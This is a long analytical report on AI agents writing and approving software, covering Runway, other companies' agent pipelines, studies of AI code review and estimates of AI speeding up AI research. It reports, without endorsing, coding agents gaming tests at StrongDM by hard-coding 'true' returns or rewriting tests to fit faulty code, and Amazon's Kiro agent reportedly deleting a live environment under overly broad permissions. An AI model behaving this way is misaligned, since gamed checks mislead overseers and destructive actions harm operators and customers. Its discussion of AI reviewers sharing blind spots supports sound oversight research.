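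To check whether quality held, Runway could compare AI and human approvals at the same risk rating and count the faults found in each change's first 30 days. Hua counts a change as reverted if a later pull request within 30 days refers to it and has "revert" in the title. This rule is easy to apply but misses changes that engineers undo under another title. Runway could also count repairs, using the method of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. It would need to check that each later fix actually repaired the earlier change, because 22.9% of agents' changes in that study had a later fix to the same files, about five times the share with a confirmed repair.

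A randomised trial would account for the remaining difference between the changes that AI and people approve. Runway could send a random half of the low-risk changes that the AI has approved to an engineer as well. Reverts are too rare to be the main measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the revert rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, Runway would need about 23,500 changes in each group, more than four months of its total merges at November's pace. If about 4% of changes needed a repair, it would have the same chance of detecting a doubling to 8% with about 550 changes in each group.

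## What have other organisations found when agents deliver their software?

Runway has not run a trial, so one way to judge its results is to check whether other teams report similar ones. Earlier sections cover accounts from OpenAI, Abnormal and Cate's team at Twill. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes the system at StrongDM, an access-management company. *Creating Slipstream* (Fletcher, 2026) describes the one at Glide, which sells a tool for building apps from plain-language descriptions.

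| Company | Starting point | Who approves a change | Main result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Empty repository, August 2025 | Usually agents; human review is optional | About a million lines and 1,500 merged pull requests in five months |
| StrongDM | A team formed in July 2025 to write no code by hand | Automatic checks and AI judges | No delivery figures |
| Abnormal | Existing product | A person, for every production change | 14 merged pull requests in May, 100 in September |
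| Twill | Product rebuilt on a new platform | Mainly CI, with more human review for database changes | 24 times as many merged pull requests after six months |
| Glide | Second version of a platform, with a new architecture | A person approves the feature, and agents check the code | Three-quarters of reviewed pull requests finished within 5.4 hours, down from 21 |

### Starting from an empty repository

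The OpenAI team decided that people would write none of the code. Three engineers, later seven, directed Codex, and OpenAI estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. That is a guess, because nobody built the product by hand for comparison. The output was too large for the engineers to read closely. Codex wrote a million lines in five months, which is more than 9,000 per working day, and the average pull request added nearly 700 lines.

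The team first put its guidance for Codex into one long file. The file took up space that Codex needed for the task and the code, and it quickly went out of date. Because so many rules were marked as important, Codex also missed the ones that mattered for a particular job.

The replacement is about 100 lines long and works as a table of contents for a folder of design documents, product specifications and plans. An agent correcting the upload message would follow the pointer to the upload specification and ignore the rest. CI checks that the documents are current and correctly linked, and a separate agent looks for documents that no longer match the code. Decisions made in Slack have to go into the repository too, since Codex can't read them in Slack.

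Each area of the product has the same layers of code, from data types to the user interface, and dependencies between layers may run in only one direction. Automatic checks enforce this structure, along with rules on naming and file size. Codex wrote the checks, and their error messages include instructions for the agent on how to fix the violation.

Codex still copied poor patterns already in the code. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They then wrote down general principles, such as using shared tools instead of writing new ones, and had agents look for code that broke them and open small pull requests to fix it. OpenAI says people can review most of these in under a minute. It doesn't yet know whether the design will stay coherent over several years.

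*Harness Engineering - first thoughts* (Böckeler, 2026), published on the software engineer Martin Fowler's site, assesses the experiment. Böckeler, who works at the consultancy Thoughtworks, notes that OpenAI benefits if people believe AI can maintain code. She finds that the measures protect the code's internal quality, but she found no account of how the team verified that the product behaved correctly. OpenAI does describe agents that operate the app and record a bug before and after the repair. But it gives no figures for faults, so readers can't tell how well those checks worked.

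Böckeler also doubts that every older codebase is worth fitting with such a harness, which matters more for a company like Runway. If a team limits files to 500 lines in a new repository, an agent has to split each file as soon as it grows too long. In a ten-year-old codebase, 900 files might already break the rule, and the team would have to split them, exempt them or drop the rule.

### Tests that the coding agent cannot see

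StrongDM's team of three began with rules that people must not write or review code. Co-founder McCarthy reports that the agents got little done until the team added tests, and that they then began to take shortcuts. One shortcut was to make a function return "true" for any input. If a test checks only that the app accepts a 1 GB file, a function that accepts every file will pass. An agent could also rewrite a test in the codebase to match its faulty code.

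The team therefore began to use scenarios, which describe what a user is trying to do from start to finish. It often keeps them outside the codebase, much as machine-learning researchers test a model on data it has not trained on. In one scenario for the upload page, a customer might choose a file that is too large, read the message, pick a smaller file and finish the upload. A function that always returned "true" would fail because the customer would never see the message.

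StrongDM uses a language model to judge whether each run would probably satisfy the user. If 930 of 1,000 runs would, the software's "satisfaction" is 93%. StrongDM prefers this to a pass or fail because much of its software contains AI and can behave differently each time.

StrongDM's software also depends on outside services such as Slack, Google Drive and the login provider Okta. The team built working imitations of six of them, so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour without reaching the real services' usage limits. It can also simulate failures that would be dangerous to cause on a live service.

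Both methods can fail. If agents keep revising the code until the hidden scenarios pass, the results gradually reveal what the scenarios require, and the team will need new ones. If the imitation of Google Drive accepts a file name that the real service rejects, the scenario will pass and the customer's upload will fail. McCarthy publishes no satisfaction scores or fault rates, so it is unclear how often either happens. The approach is also expensive. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI usage, or about $250,000 over a working year.

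### Choosing the right work for agents

In an early week-long pilot at Abnormal, agents opened 19 pull requests for 13 of one team's 16 tickets, and none fixed its ticket on the first try. At least six of the 16 tickets needed no code change. Abnormal's research agents now have to decide first whether a ticket needs new code.

The company also found that agents could easily open pull requests nobody wanted to read. Nearly half of the pull requests that people asked for were merged, but most of those triggered by an automatic rule never got a human review. Among those that people requested between June and September, 55% were merged if someone was assigned to them on GitHub and 28% if nobody was. Part of that gap may be because people assign themselves to the changes they most want.

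Results also varied widely between projects. In the four strongest, all run by internal engineering teams, 61% to 82% of the agents' pull requests merged. In the customer-issue project only 18.6% did, because most of its tickets needed a product manager to clarify them first. The success rate a company reports for the same agents can therefore depend heavily on which tickets it counts.

At Twill, Cate attributes the falling share of features to the team's size. Two engineers can specify only so many features, but guardrail work is more mechanical and agents can do much more of it. The published shares imply that guardrail pull requests rose about 72-fold, while feature pull requests rose sixfold.

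The extra guardrails may have improved reliability. Twill shipped about ten hotfixes (extra same-day releases for severe faults) in August and one in September. But around half of August's hotfixes came in the week of a launch, so the underlying improvement is smaller than it looks. The median time a pull request stayed open rose from 1.2 to 3.5 hours. Cate attributes this to a crowded merge queue and more complex database changes, and accepts slower merging because incidents are such a burden for two people.

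Twill's agents had instructions from the start to test their changes, but they did so reliably only after CI began to require it. A required test can still be a bad one, so agents must now also use mutation testing, which introduces small faults into the code to check whether the tests detect them.

### Glide's three stations

Glide's Slipstream system is the closest parallel to Runway's delivery line. One agent builds a feature from a specification. A second checks it with automatic tests, and a person then confirms that the feature does what was asked, without reviewing the code line by line. The change goes live behind a feature flag, and another agent monitors it. When a release makes the service worse, that agent alerts a person and reverts the change if nobody responds.

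When a fault gets through at Glide, an agent finds the cause and writes a repair, and a person judges whether the code is safe to ship. Glide reserves human code review for these repairs, while Runway reserves it for changes with a high risk rating or a code owner.

A person who approves the feature instead of the code can miss problems. In the earlier example, they would see exactly the login message the engineer asked for, and could approve it without noticing the security problem.

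Fletcher reports that agents now review 90% of changes without a person, and that the median time from merge to production fell from 23 hours to 14 minutes. Ten employees outside engineering have shipped 37 changes. Glide's first AI platform took eight months to build, and the new version matched it in 90 days with the same AI model and tools.

A newer model therefore cannot explain the speedup, but other factors might. The team was building the product for a second time and already knew what it needed. It had also combined its repositories and moved to a different hosting provider. Fletcher gives no fault or revert rate, so the figures don't show whether quality suffered.

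### Growth across the industry

Companies with disappointing results have less reason to publish them, so broader data is a useful check on these accounts. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), an annual report on activity on the code-hosting site, shows that the share of pull requests that began with an agent's draft rose from 17% in March to over 40% in September. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) puts September's count at 110 million, about six times March's.

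These figures imply that other pull requests also grew, from roughly 90 million to as many as 165 million. Some of those probably involved agents too. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) explains that GitHub counts only the agents it can detect. Runway's totals have the same problem.

Agents' pull requests have also become more likely to be merged. According to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), the share merged within two weeks rose from 83% for those opened in February to 90% for those opened in September. The rate for other pull requests was about 86% in both months. The rise could be due to better models or to more developers merging their agents' work without much review.

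CircleCI runs automatic checks for other companies, so it can compare activity before and after a merge. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) reports that the average number of workflows (runs of a set of checks) grew by 59% in the year to September 2025, while the median team's grew by only 4%. The median team ran 15% more workflows on changes in development but 7% fewer on main, the branch that changes are merged into.

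CircleCI's *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery report* (2026) found a slight improvement. The share of workflows on main that succeeded rose to 76.7%, from 70.8% in the previous report, but was still below the mid-80s rates of 2023 and 2024. Median activity on changes in development was up 7.7% on the year before, while activity on main was flat.

Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* (2026) reports that merged pull requests on GitHub grew fourfold in a year. This looks very different from CircleCI's figures, but the two are compatible because a median doesn't show rapid growth among the busiest teams, and GitHub's growth accelerated around June, at the end of CircleCI's second quarter. @IT reports that about 55% of commits since June went to new repositories, so much of the growth may come from new projects rather than from established teams delivering faster.

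CircleCI's busiest 5% run about nine times as many workflows on main as the median. But Bowley points out in *More code, less delivery* that the average run in the annual report's top group lasted six seconds, too short for much real testing. Workflow counts don't measure delivered changes either. Among CircleCI's 20 busiest customers, about a third of runs start from something other than a code push, such as a schedule. CircleCI also sells tools to relieve the bottleneck it describes.

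DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, relies mainly on surveys. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) drew on responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals and concluded that AI amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. Harvey (2025), who leads DORA, summarises the effect in *DORA 2025* as higher throughput, often with less stability, and told TechTarget that the overall improvement was not huge.

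@IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026) explains a warning in DORA's latest report, from June 2026, on the return on investment in AI. Productivity often falls at first, while teams learn new methods, check more code and find that testing and approval can't keep up. Abnormal's pilot fits that pattern. But a manager whose team has slowed down can't tell from the pattern alone whether the slowdown is temporary or the project is failing.

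### What happens to agents' pull requests

Academic studies can compare agents' work with people's more directly, though most of their data comes from 2025. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a study of 717 closed agent pull requests in which a third of the rejections had no visible reason. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that people's pull requests were more likely to be merged when they had more review activity, but agents' were less likely. A long discussion between colleagues may mean that both want to finish the change, while a reviewer can abandon an agent's work without offending anyone.

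Which agent's code does best after merging depends on the measure. Two studies of AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests, rank the agents in nearly opposite orders. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked for reverts within 90 days, while Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for confirmed repairs within 30 days.

| Agent | Changes with a revert | Changes with a confirmed repair |
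|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% |

One reason may be that Kraishan counts a change as reverted if any later commit to the file it edited most has a message that looks like a revert. In a frequently edited file, that commit may have undone somebody else's work. This helps explain why 11.5% of people's changes count as reverted, and why these rates are not comparable with Runway's one in a thousand. The agents also worked in different projects, so neither column is a fair comparison of them.

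Studies of how long agents' code lasts have a similar problem. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed the same 854,139 lines in 88 ways. When they treated each line as separate evidence, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed developers changing Devin's code sooner than people's. This method would count one decision to clean up 5,000 lines as 5,000 pieces of evidence. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only three comparisons showed the difference, no more than they would expect by chance.

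Code from more closely supervised agents, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than people's code under almost every method. Rahman and colleagues also cast some doubt on Xia and Miller's finding that agents' lines need more corrective changes. When they applied that study's design to their own data, the result depended on how they identified corrective changes. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels, while language models agreed with them about as well as a second person did. Xia and Miller used rules, with a language model for unclear cases, and report close agreement with one author's labels on 100 commits.

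Agents may fix most of the bugs in their own code while people do most of the later work of extending it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents made most of the repairs to their own changes, but they cite another study in which people made 83% of the commits to files that agents had created. Both can be true, because most later edits to a file are not repairs.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also found that, within a project, an agent's change that took ten times as many commits to finish had about six times the odds of needing a repair. A company could therefore use the number of commits when rating risk. A change that an agent and its reviewer have passed back and forth many times may deserve a human reader, even if the reviewer has no objections left.

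### Where the five companies agree and differ

In at least four of the five companies, people's time became the limit once agents wrote most of the code. OpenAI ran short of people to test the product, Glide and Abnormal ran short of attention for reviews, and Twill could not specify features fast enough. All five responded by giving the agents better context, stricter structure or more checks. The model still has to be good enough. McCarthy says that before a Claude model released in October 2024, errors piled up during long coding tasks until the software collapsed.

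The companies differ most over what a person must approve. Abnormal requires approval for every production change, Glide requires it for every feature, and OpenAI has no specific approval requirement. The harm a mistake could cause may explain part of this difference. OpenAI's product was an internal trial version with hundreds of users, whereas Abnormal's agents change a security product that customers already rely on. Glide limits the harm with feature flags and automatic reverts, which may make it safer to have fewer people reading code.

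The five organisations also measure different things. OpenAI emphasises output, Glide emphasises speed, and Abnormal emphasises the share of pull requests that merge, while Twill also tracks severe faults. None of the five publishes fault rates for both agent-approved and human-approved changes, so their results are little help in judging Runway's claim that quality did not fall.

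## What can go wrong when AI approves code written by AI?

There are no fault rates to compare, so the argument over AI approval is about how it could fail. Critics worry that the AI reviewer will miss the same faults as the coding agent, and that engineers will lose track of code they no longer read. They also ask who is responsible when AI-approved code fails. Defenders reply that the human approval it replaces was often a formality.

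### Faults that both agents miss

A second check helps most when it catches the faults the first one misses. Suppose the coding agent's own checks and the AI reviewer each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, 1% of faults will get past both, but if they always miss the same faults, 10% will, as many as without the reviewer.

Between these extremes, the share of faults that both miss is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the miss rate of each and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of 0.5, both miss 55 faults in 1,000. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the number to 19, from 10 with no correlation.

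Two agents can share a mistake because their models learned from similar data, or because somebody gave both the same wrong information. Runway's reviewer sees the plan, which helps it notice code that departs from the plan. But if the plan lists a 5 GB upload limit for paying customers and the company has since raised it to 10 GB, the code will match the plan and the reviewer may approve it.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) measures how far agents' mistakes overlap. Agents wrote 69 versions of the same program, using 23 models and three programming languages. The program decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After an initial screening, the researchers ran the 48 remaining versions on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures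 had been independent.

Many versions contained the same geometry mistake. The specification asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Faulty programs often failed in the same way even when they came from different agent systems. Of 158 such pairs, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. A 1986 experiment with 27 programmers found that people also share mistakes on this task.

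Ron and colleagues also let the programs vote in groups of three, which cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very bad program had caused more than half of the original failures, and the other programs outvoted it. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs because at least two of their programs had the same fault.

Better models may not fix this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Those were multiple-choice questions with few wrong options, so the overlap in code review could be smaller.

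Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers more directly, using 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair missed 65 errors. By the formula above, independent reviewers with the same individual scores would have missed about 54.

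This result favours using two different models, but only weakly. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. But on code alone, Claude scored higher than GPT-5.4 once Song counted false alarms. The automatic scoring compared each review with descriptions in Korean, so it may have underrated Claude's reviews, many of which were in English. Claude also planted the errors, which may be easier for it to recognise than mistakes it makes unknowingly.

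A reviewer might also be too lenient with code written by the same model. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that this depends mainly on where the review takes place. In a fresh conversation, a model 99% of the time rated a patch that passed its tests above one that failed. This fell to 89% when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same response. Just telling a model that it had written the patch did not produce the bias.

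Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, found one clear case of a model preferring its own code, in Claude Haiku 4.5. The preference disappeared when they removed comments and standardised variable names, so Haiku had probably been responding to style. A separate reviewing agent like Runway's should therefore avoid much of this bias if it doesn't inherit the coding agent's conversation.

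A fresh copy of the model that wrote the code can catch serious mistakes in it. Tech Trenches' *AI Coding Pipeline* describes a reviewing agent that found a security flaw in code the same model had just written. The flaw would have let any user write in anyone else's chat. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude caught all five ordinary bugs in every run, although a Claude model had written the code. But for five bugs that required specialist knowledge, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, even with reviewers from three model families. Switching models doesn't help if none of them has the necessary knowledge.

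Different evidence may therefore matter more than different models. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment in which models voting on the same evidence approved 62.9% of risky proposals, compared with 22.9% when the evidence came from independent sources. Tests that run the product provide independent evidence. In the upload example, a tester who tries larger and larger files on a paying account will find that the app accepts 7 GB, whatever limit the plan gives.

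Sometimes an AI reviewer names a problem in the code and approves it anyway. Shen and colleagues looked at reviews that had passed a wrong patch. In 163 of them, the reviewer had named a specific problem with how the code worked, while in 106 it had raised no concern. A company could hold back any change for which the reviewer names such a problem. This would catch more faults but also cause more false alarms.

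### Losing track of the code

Osmani argues that people who stop reading their software will stop understanding it. He calls the result "comprehension debt", the growing gap between how much code exists and how much of it anyone understands. Tests can keep passing while this gap widens, so a team may not notice it until something breaks and the agents can't fix it.

His main example comes from Dex Horthy, co-founder of HumanLayer, which sells a workspace for coding agents. Horthy ran an automated factory for about four months without anyone looking at the code, and then had to debug a major failure painstakingly by hand. In Dev Interrupted's podcast discussion *Why software factories fail without humans* (2026), Horthy explains that bad code can do more lasting damage than a bad product from an ordinary factory. Badly designed code stays in the codebase, where every later change has to work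 with it, whereas a finished car has no effect on the next one.

The same thing happened to Osmani (2026) on a small scale. In *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, he describes merging an agent's code for marking favourites in an app. The tests passed and the feature seemed fine in the browser. A couple of days later, he wanted to change what happened when a user tapped the icon and found he could not explain how the feature worked. He had to go through it step by step before he could guide the agent.

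These are two anecdotes, and Horthy's company sells a way to keep people involved. Neither shows how quickly understanding fades across a whole team or how much harm that does. Osmani had also approved the favourites feature himself, so requiring a person's approval would not have prevented the problem unless that person also read the code.

Others doubt that people need to understand the code at all. *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, on Martin Fowler's site, describes an arrangement in which people run a "why" loop, turning ideas into working software and judging the result, while agents run a "how" loop that produces the code. If agents can keep changing the code successfully, it may not matter whether a person would find it clean. But Horthy's experience suggests that a codebase can reach a state that agents can't repair. Agents have improved quickly, though, and future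 ones may be able to repair code that today's can't.

Osmani would have people judge the product's purpose, its design and the limits on what agents may do, rather than read everything. Reading a 200-line plan before the work starts is quicker than working out the same decision from 2,000 lines of finished code. Runway's engineers already approve a plan for each agent task, but the agent's code may differ from the plan.

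Osmani suggests in *Own the Outer Loop* that people also read a sample of the agents' output. Suppose agents merge 1,000 changes and engineers read 50 of them at random. If the agents repeat a mistake in 5% of changes, such as copying a function instead of reusing it, the sample has a 92% chance of including at least one example. But if only one of the 1,000 changes is dangerous, the sample has a 95% chance of missing it. Sampling can keep engineers familiar with the code and expose recurring problems, but it can't replace reviewing risky changes individually.

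Agents could also record why they chose an approach. Osmani points out that code often preserves a decision but not the reason for it. An engineer who finds the vague login message from the earlier example might well make it more specific, unless a note explains that it is vague for security reasons.

### Approval after a glance

The engineer in Sentry's "slopware factory" essay approved the agent's change despite expecting to find a mistake in it later. The approval met the company's review requirement. Approving the change was reasonable because it only deleted an abandoned experiment, but the approval was weak evidence that the code was right.

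Removing human approval loses little if reviewers only glance at the code. Suppose 1,000 low-risk changes contain ten faults that the AI reviewer has missed. Dropping human approval would let one more fault through if people glance at the changes and catch one fault in ten, but five more if they read carefully and catch half. A company that only counts approvals can't tell which kind of review it would be removing.

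Sometimes the records don't show whether a person made the decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines this problem at Bashi AI, a London credit-analysis software startup where Manji is technical lead. Excluding those from an automatic updating tool, there were 263 merges into main between 3 and 16 October, and all had an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them, the only approval came from an agent using Manji's account. In some cases the agent was passing on Manji's decision and in others Manji had left the decision to the agent, but neither GitHub nor Manji recorded which.

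Bashi AI has only three engineers, but human review is often hard to see in larger samples too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares agents' and people's pull requests in the same open-source projects. Its figures imply that people visibly took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones. Some maintainers read changes without commenting, so the true shares could be higher. But about a quarter of people's comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent.

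Among projects with pull requests from agents, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). Projects skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of their bug fixes, which suggests that maintainers were already choosing which changes to review.

Careful human review can catch real bugs, including half of those in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. But METR's blind test suggests that review standards varied even before coding agents became common.

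Manji asked the other two engineers at Bashi AI when their reviews had changed an outcome. Both said review mattered when they checked a change against something outside the diff. An engineer who remembers why the login message is vague can therefore contribute knowledge that an AI reviewer may lack, while one who only checks that the diff matches its description probably adds much less.

Several rounds of review can still miss a fault. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear the model's older reasoning from sessions left unused for an hour. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that a bug cleared the reasoning on every later turn instead of just once, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. According to Anthropic, the change had passed several human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests, and engineers needed over a week to find the cause.

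Anthropic later ran its AI reviewer on the pull requests that caused the bug. Human reviewers had missed it, but Claude Opus 4.7 found it when given all the relevant repositories, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is only one bug, and Anthropic already knew about it when it ran the test.

### Who controls production, and who answers for it?

Separation of duties means nobody can both make a change and release it alone. It protects a company against honest mistakes and dishonest employees. Bashi AI was preparing for SOC 2, an audit of how a company protects its customers' data. Manji explains that, under the audit, companies should authorise, test and approve changes in a controlled way but do not need a second person to review each one. Bashi AI chose to use approvals from someone other than the change's author as its evidence.

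An AI approval could also serve as evidence if the records clearly show that an AI gave it. Manji reports that GitHub's Copilot reviewer can now give approvals that count towards the number a project requires. An auditor learns more from an approval under the agent's own name than from one under the name of a person who may not have read the change. However, two agents with different names are not necessarily independent. If one engineer writes the instructions for both, a mistake in those instructions can affect both the code and its review.

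Deployment settings and secrets need human owners because a mistake in them can affect much more than one feature. Deployment settings control how every change reaches customers, and a single access key may open the whole customer database. Reverting a change will not make a leaked key secret again or bring back deleted data. If agents can edit the settings that limit them, those limits offer little protection. Runway requires a code owner to approve changes to deployment settings and secrets.

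What agents can access matters as well as how their code is approved. Manji recommends that agents' credentials not give them access to the controls they work under. Osmani points to Vercel, which runs agents in isolated environments with only the secrets each task needs. In that setup, an agent that goes wrong while correcting the upload message can't reach the billing system.

A dispute over an outage at Amazon shows why access matters. In *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, Landymore summarises a Financial Times report on a 13-hour disruption in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The agent had the same permissions as a human operator, and the engineers had not required a second person's approval.

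Amazon denies that AI caused the disruption. It blames a user's misconfigured access controls and argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also stresses that the disruption affected one service, used by customers to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions.

Both accounts describe access that was too broad, and Amazon responded partly by requiring peer review for production access, where one action could do serious damage. The agent was acting on a live system, so a better pull request reviewer might never have seen the change. Companies that automate code approval still need separate limits on what agents can do in production.

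People can easily overstate or understate AI's role in a failure. After reports that AI-written code had caused outages on its shopping site in 2026, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer had followed wrong advice that the tool took from an outdated internal wiki.

Surveys have a similar problem. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. If agents write 80% of a company's changes, they will write about 80% of its faulty changes even if they are as reliable as people. A fair comparison would use the outage rate per change, for changes of similar difficulty.

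Whatever the cause of a failure, customers will expect the company to put it right. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* calls it striking that StrongDM, which sells security software, treats human code review as an obstacle. Osmani thinks people must still decide which checks to trust and when the evidence is good enough to ship, and that "the agent wrote it" is no excuse when the product fails.

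In a system like Runway's, the person who set the task may never have seen the code, and the approver may be a program. A company can still make people responsible by naming an owner for each part of the product and another for the rules that allow AI approval. If the upload message is wrong, the owner of the upload page has to get it fixed. If the risk agent rated a dangerous login change as low risk, the owner of the approval rules also has to explain why the system let it through and keep it from happening again.

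## What does this say about AI speeding up AI development?

Runway trains AI models and sells products built on them, so faster engineering there could also speed up AI progress. The effect depends on what the engineers are building. Correcting the upload message gives customers a clearer error but doesn't help develop the next video model. Repairing the program that feeds video clips to the training computers gets researchers back to work sooner. The research itself consists of choosing a change to the model, training a version with that change, and judging whether its videos are better.

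Alvarez measures pull requests, which could contain product code or research tools. The figures for writing, review and approval don't measure how fast Runway trains models or finishes experiments.

### Why faster coding speeds up the whole job less

Amdahl's law, which engineers first used to predict how much a computer program would gain from faster hardware, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job:

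speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Here *f* is the share of the original time that the accelerated part took, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. According to Dubach (2026), writing code takes 25% to 35% of the time in software development. Suppose a job takes 100 hours, 30 of them spent on code, and agents make the coding ten times faster. The coding now takes three hours and the other work still takes 70, so the job takes 73 hours and is about 1.37 times faster. Even if the coding took no time, the job would be only about 1.43 times faster.

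The result improves as agents take over more stations. The table uses an invented 100-hour job in which people also spend 20 hours deciding what to build, and agents work ten times faster at every station they take over.

| Stations that agents have taken over | Share of original time | Hours the job now takes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and passing CI | 30% | 73 | 1.37 |
| Also review | 45% | 59.5 | 1.68 |
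| Also approval | 60% | 46 | 2.17 |
| Also QA and repairs | 80% | 28 | 3.57 |

Review and approval each save 13.5 hours, but approval adds more to the speed-up because the job is already shorter by then. In the last row, deciding what to build takes 20 of the remaining 28 hours.

In research, computer runs may remain slow. Suppose an experiment takes three days of coding, five days of training and two days of studying the results. Coding ten times faster cuts the total from ten days to 7.3. If agents also study the results ten times faster, the total falls to 5.5 days. Training still takes five days, so speeding up the other work can at most double the experiment's original speed.

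Researchers can start other experiments while they wait, but those need computing power too. If a company's computers can finish 20 runs a week and agents help researchers prepare 40, half will have to wait. The researchers then gain more from choosing better experiments or reducing the computing power each run needs than from preparing more.

AI can help make training runs cheaper. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude has to speed up code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The test has a fixed goal and starts from code with a lot of room for improvement, so full-scale training runs might gain much less.

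### What AI developers report about themselves

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it is measured in lines of code without regard to quality.

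Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, asks what eight times as much code means for research. Amdahl's law assumes that each project needs a fixed amount of code. If that were true and researchers used to spend half their time coding, their code output could at most double, however fast coding became. An eightfold increase therefore means they are also using code for things they would not have done before.

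Kwa instead uses a standard economic formula in which extra code keeps adding to research output, but by less and less. The formula raises the growth in code to the power of the share of time spent coding. If researchers spend half their time coding, an eightfold increase in code lets each get 8^0.5, or about 2.83, times as much done. Research also needs computing power, and Kwa borrows an estimate that overall progress grows with researchers' output to the power of 0.55. With computing power held constant, progress would therefore be about 1.77 times faster.

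Both results assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Kwa uses an earlier METR trial to make a rough estimate that AI takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing. If so, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold, and the same formulas give 2.1 times the output per researcher and 1.5 times the progress. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the analysis.

Anthropic also has some evidence about research itself, from an AI safety experiment. In about a week, two people closed 23% of the gap between a weak training method and the best possible result. Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

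Other developers describe a similar trend. According to therandomarchivist's *2027*, Google CEO Sundar Pichai told investors in October that AI was already improving the company's training and release speed.

Staff surveys give larger gains but are hard to trust. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no".

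### What METR's trials with developers found

METR has good reason to distrust such estimates. In a randomised trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so the result is now mainly useful as evidence that self-reports can be unreliable.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones needed 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, so neither result establishes a speed-up.

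METR thinks the real benefit was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them by hand. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts five to nine hours each and the other five to one hour each. AI would halve the total time. But if the developer enters only the five nine-hour tasks in the trial, METR would measure a saving of 10%.

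METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Kwa reports that engineers and researchers in later METR surveys estimated that AI made them about twice as fast, and that a randomised trial wasn't possible because they were reluctant to work without AI.

### How much faster is Anthropic progressing?

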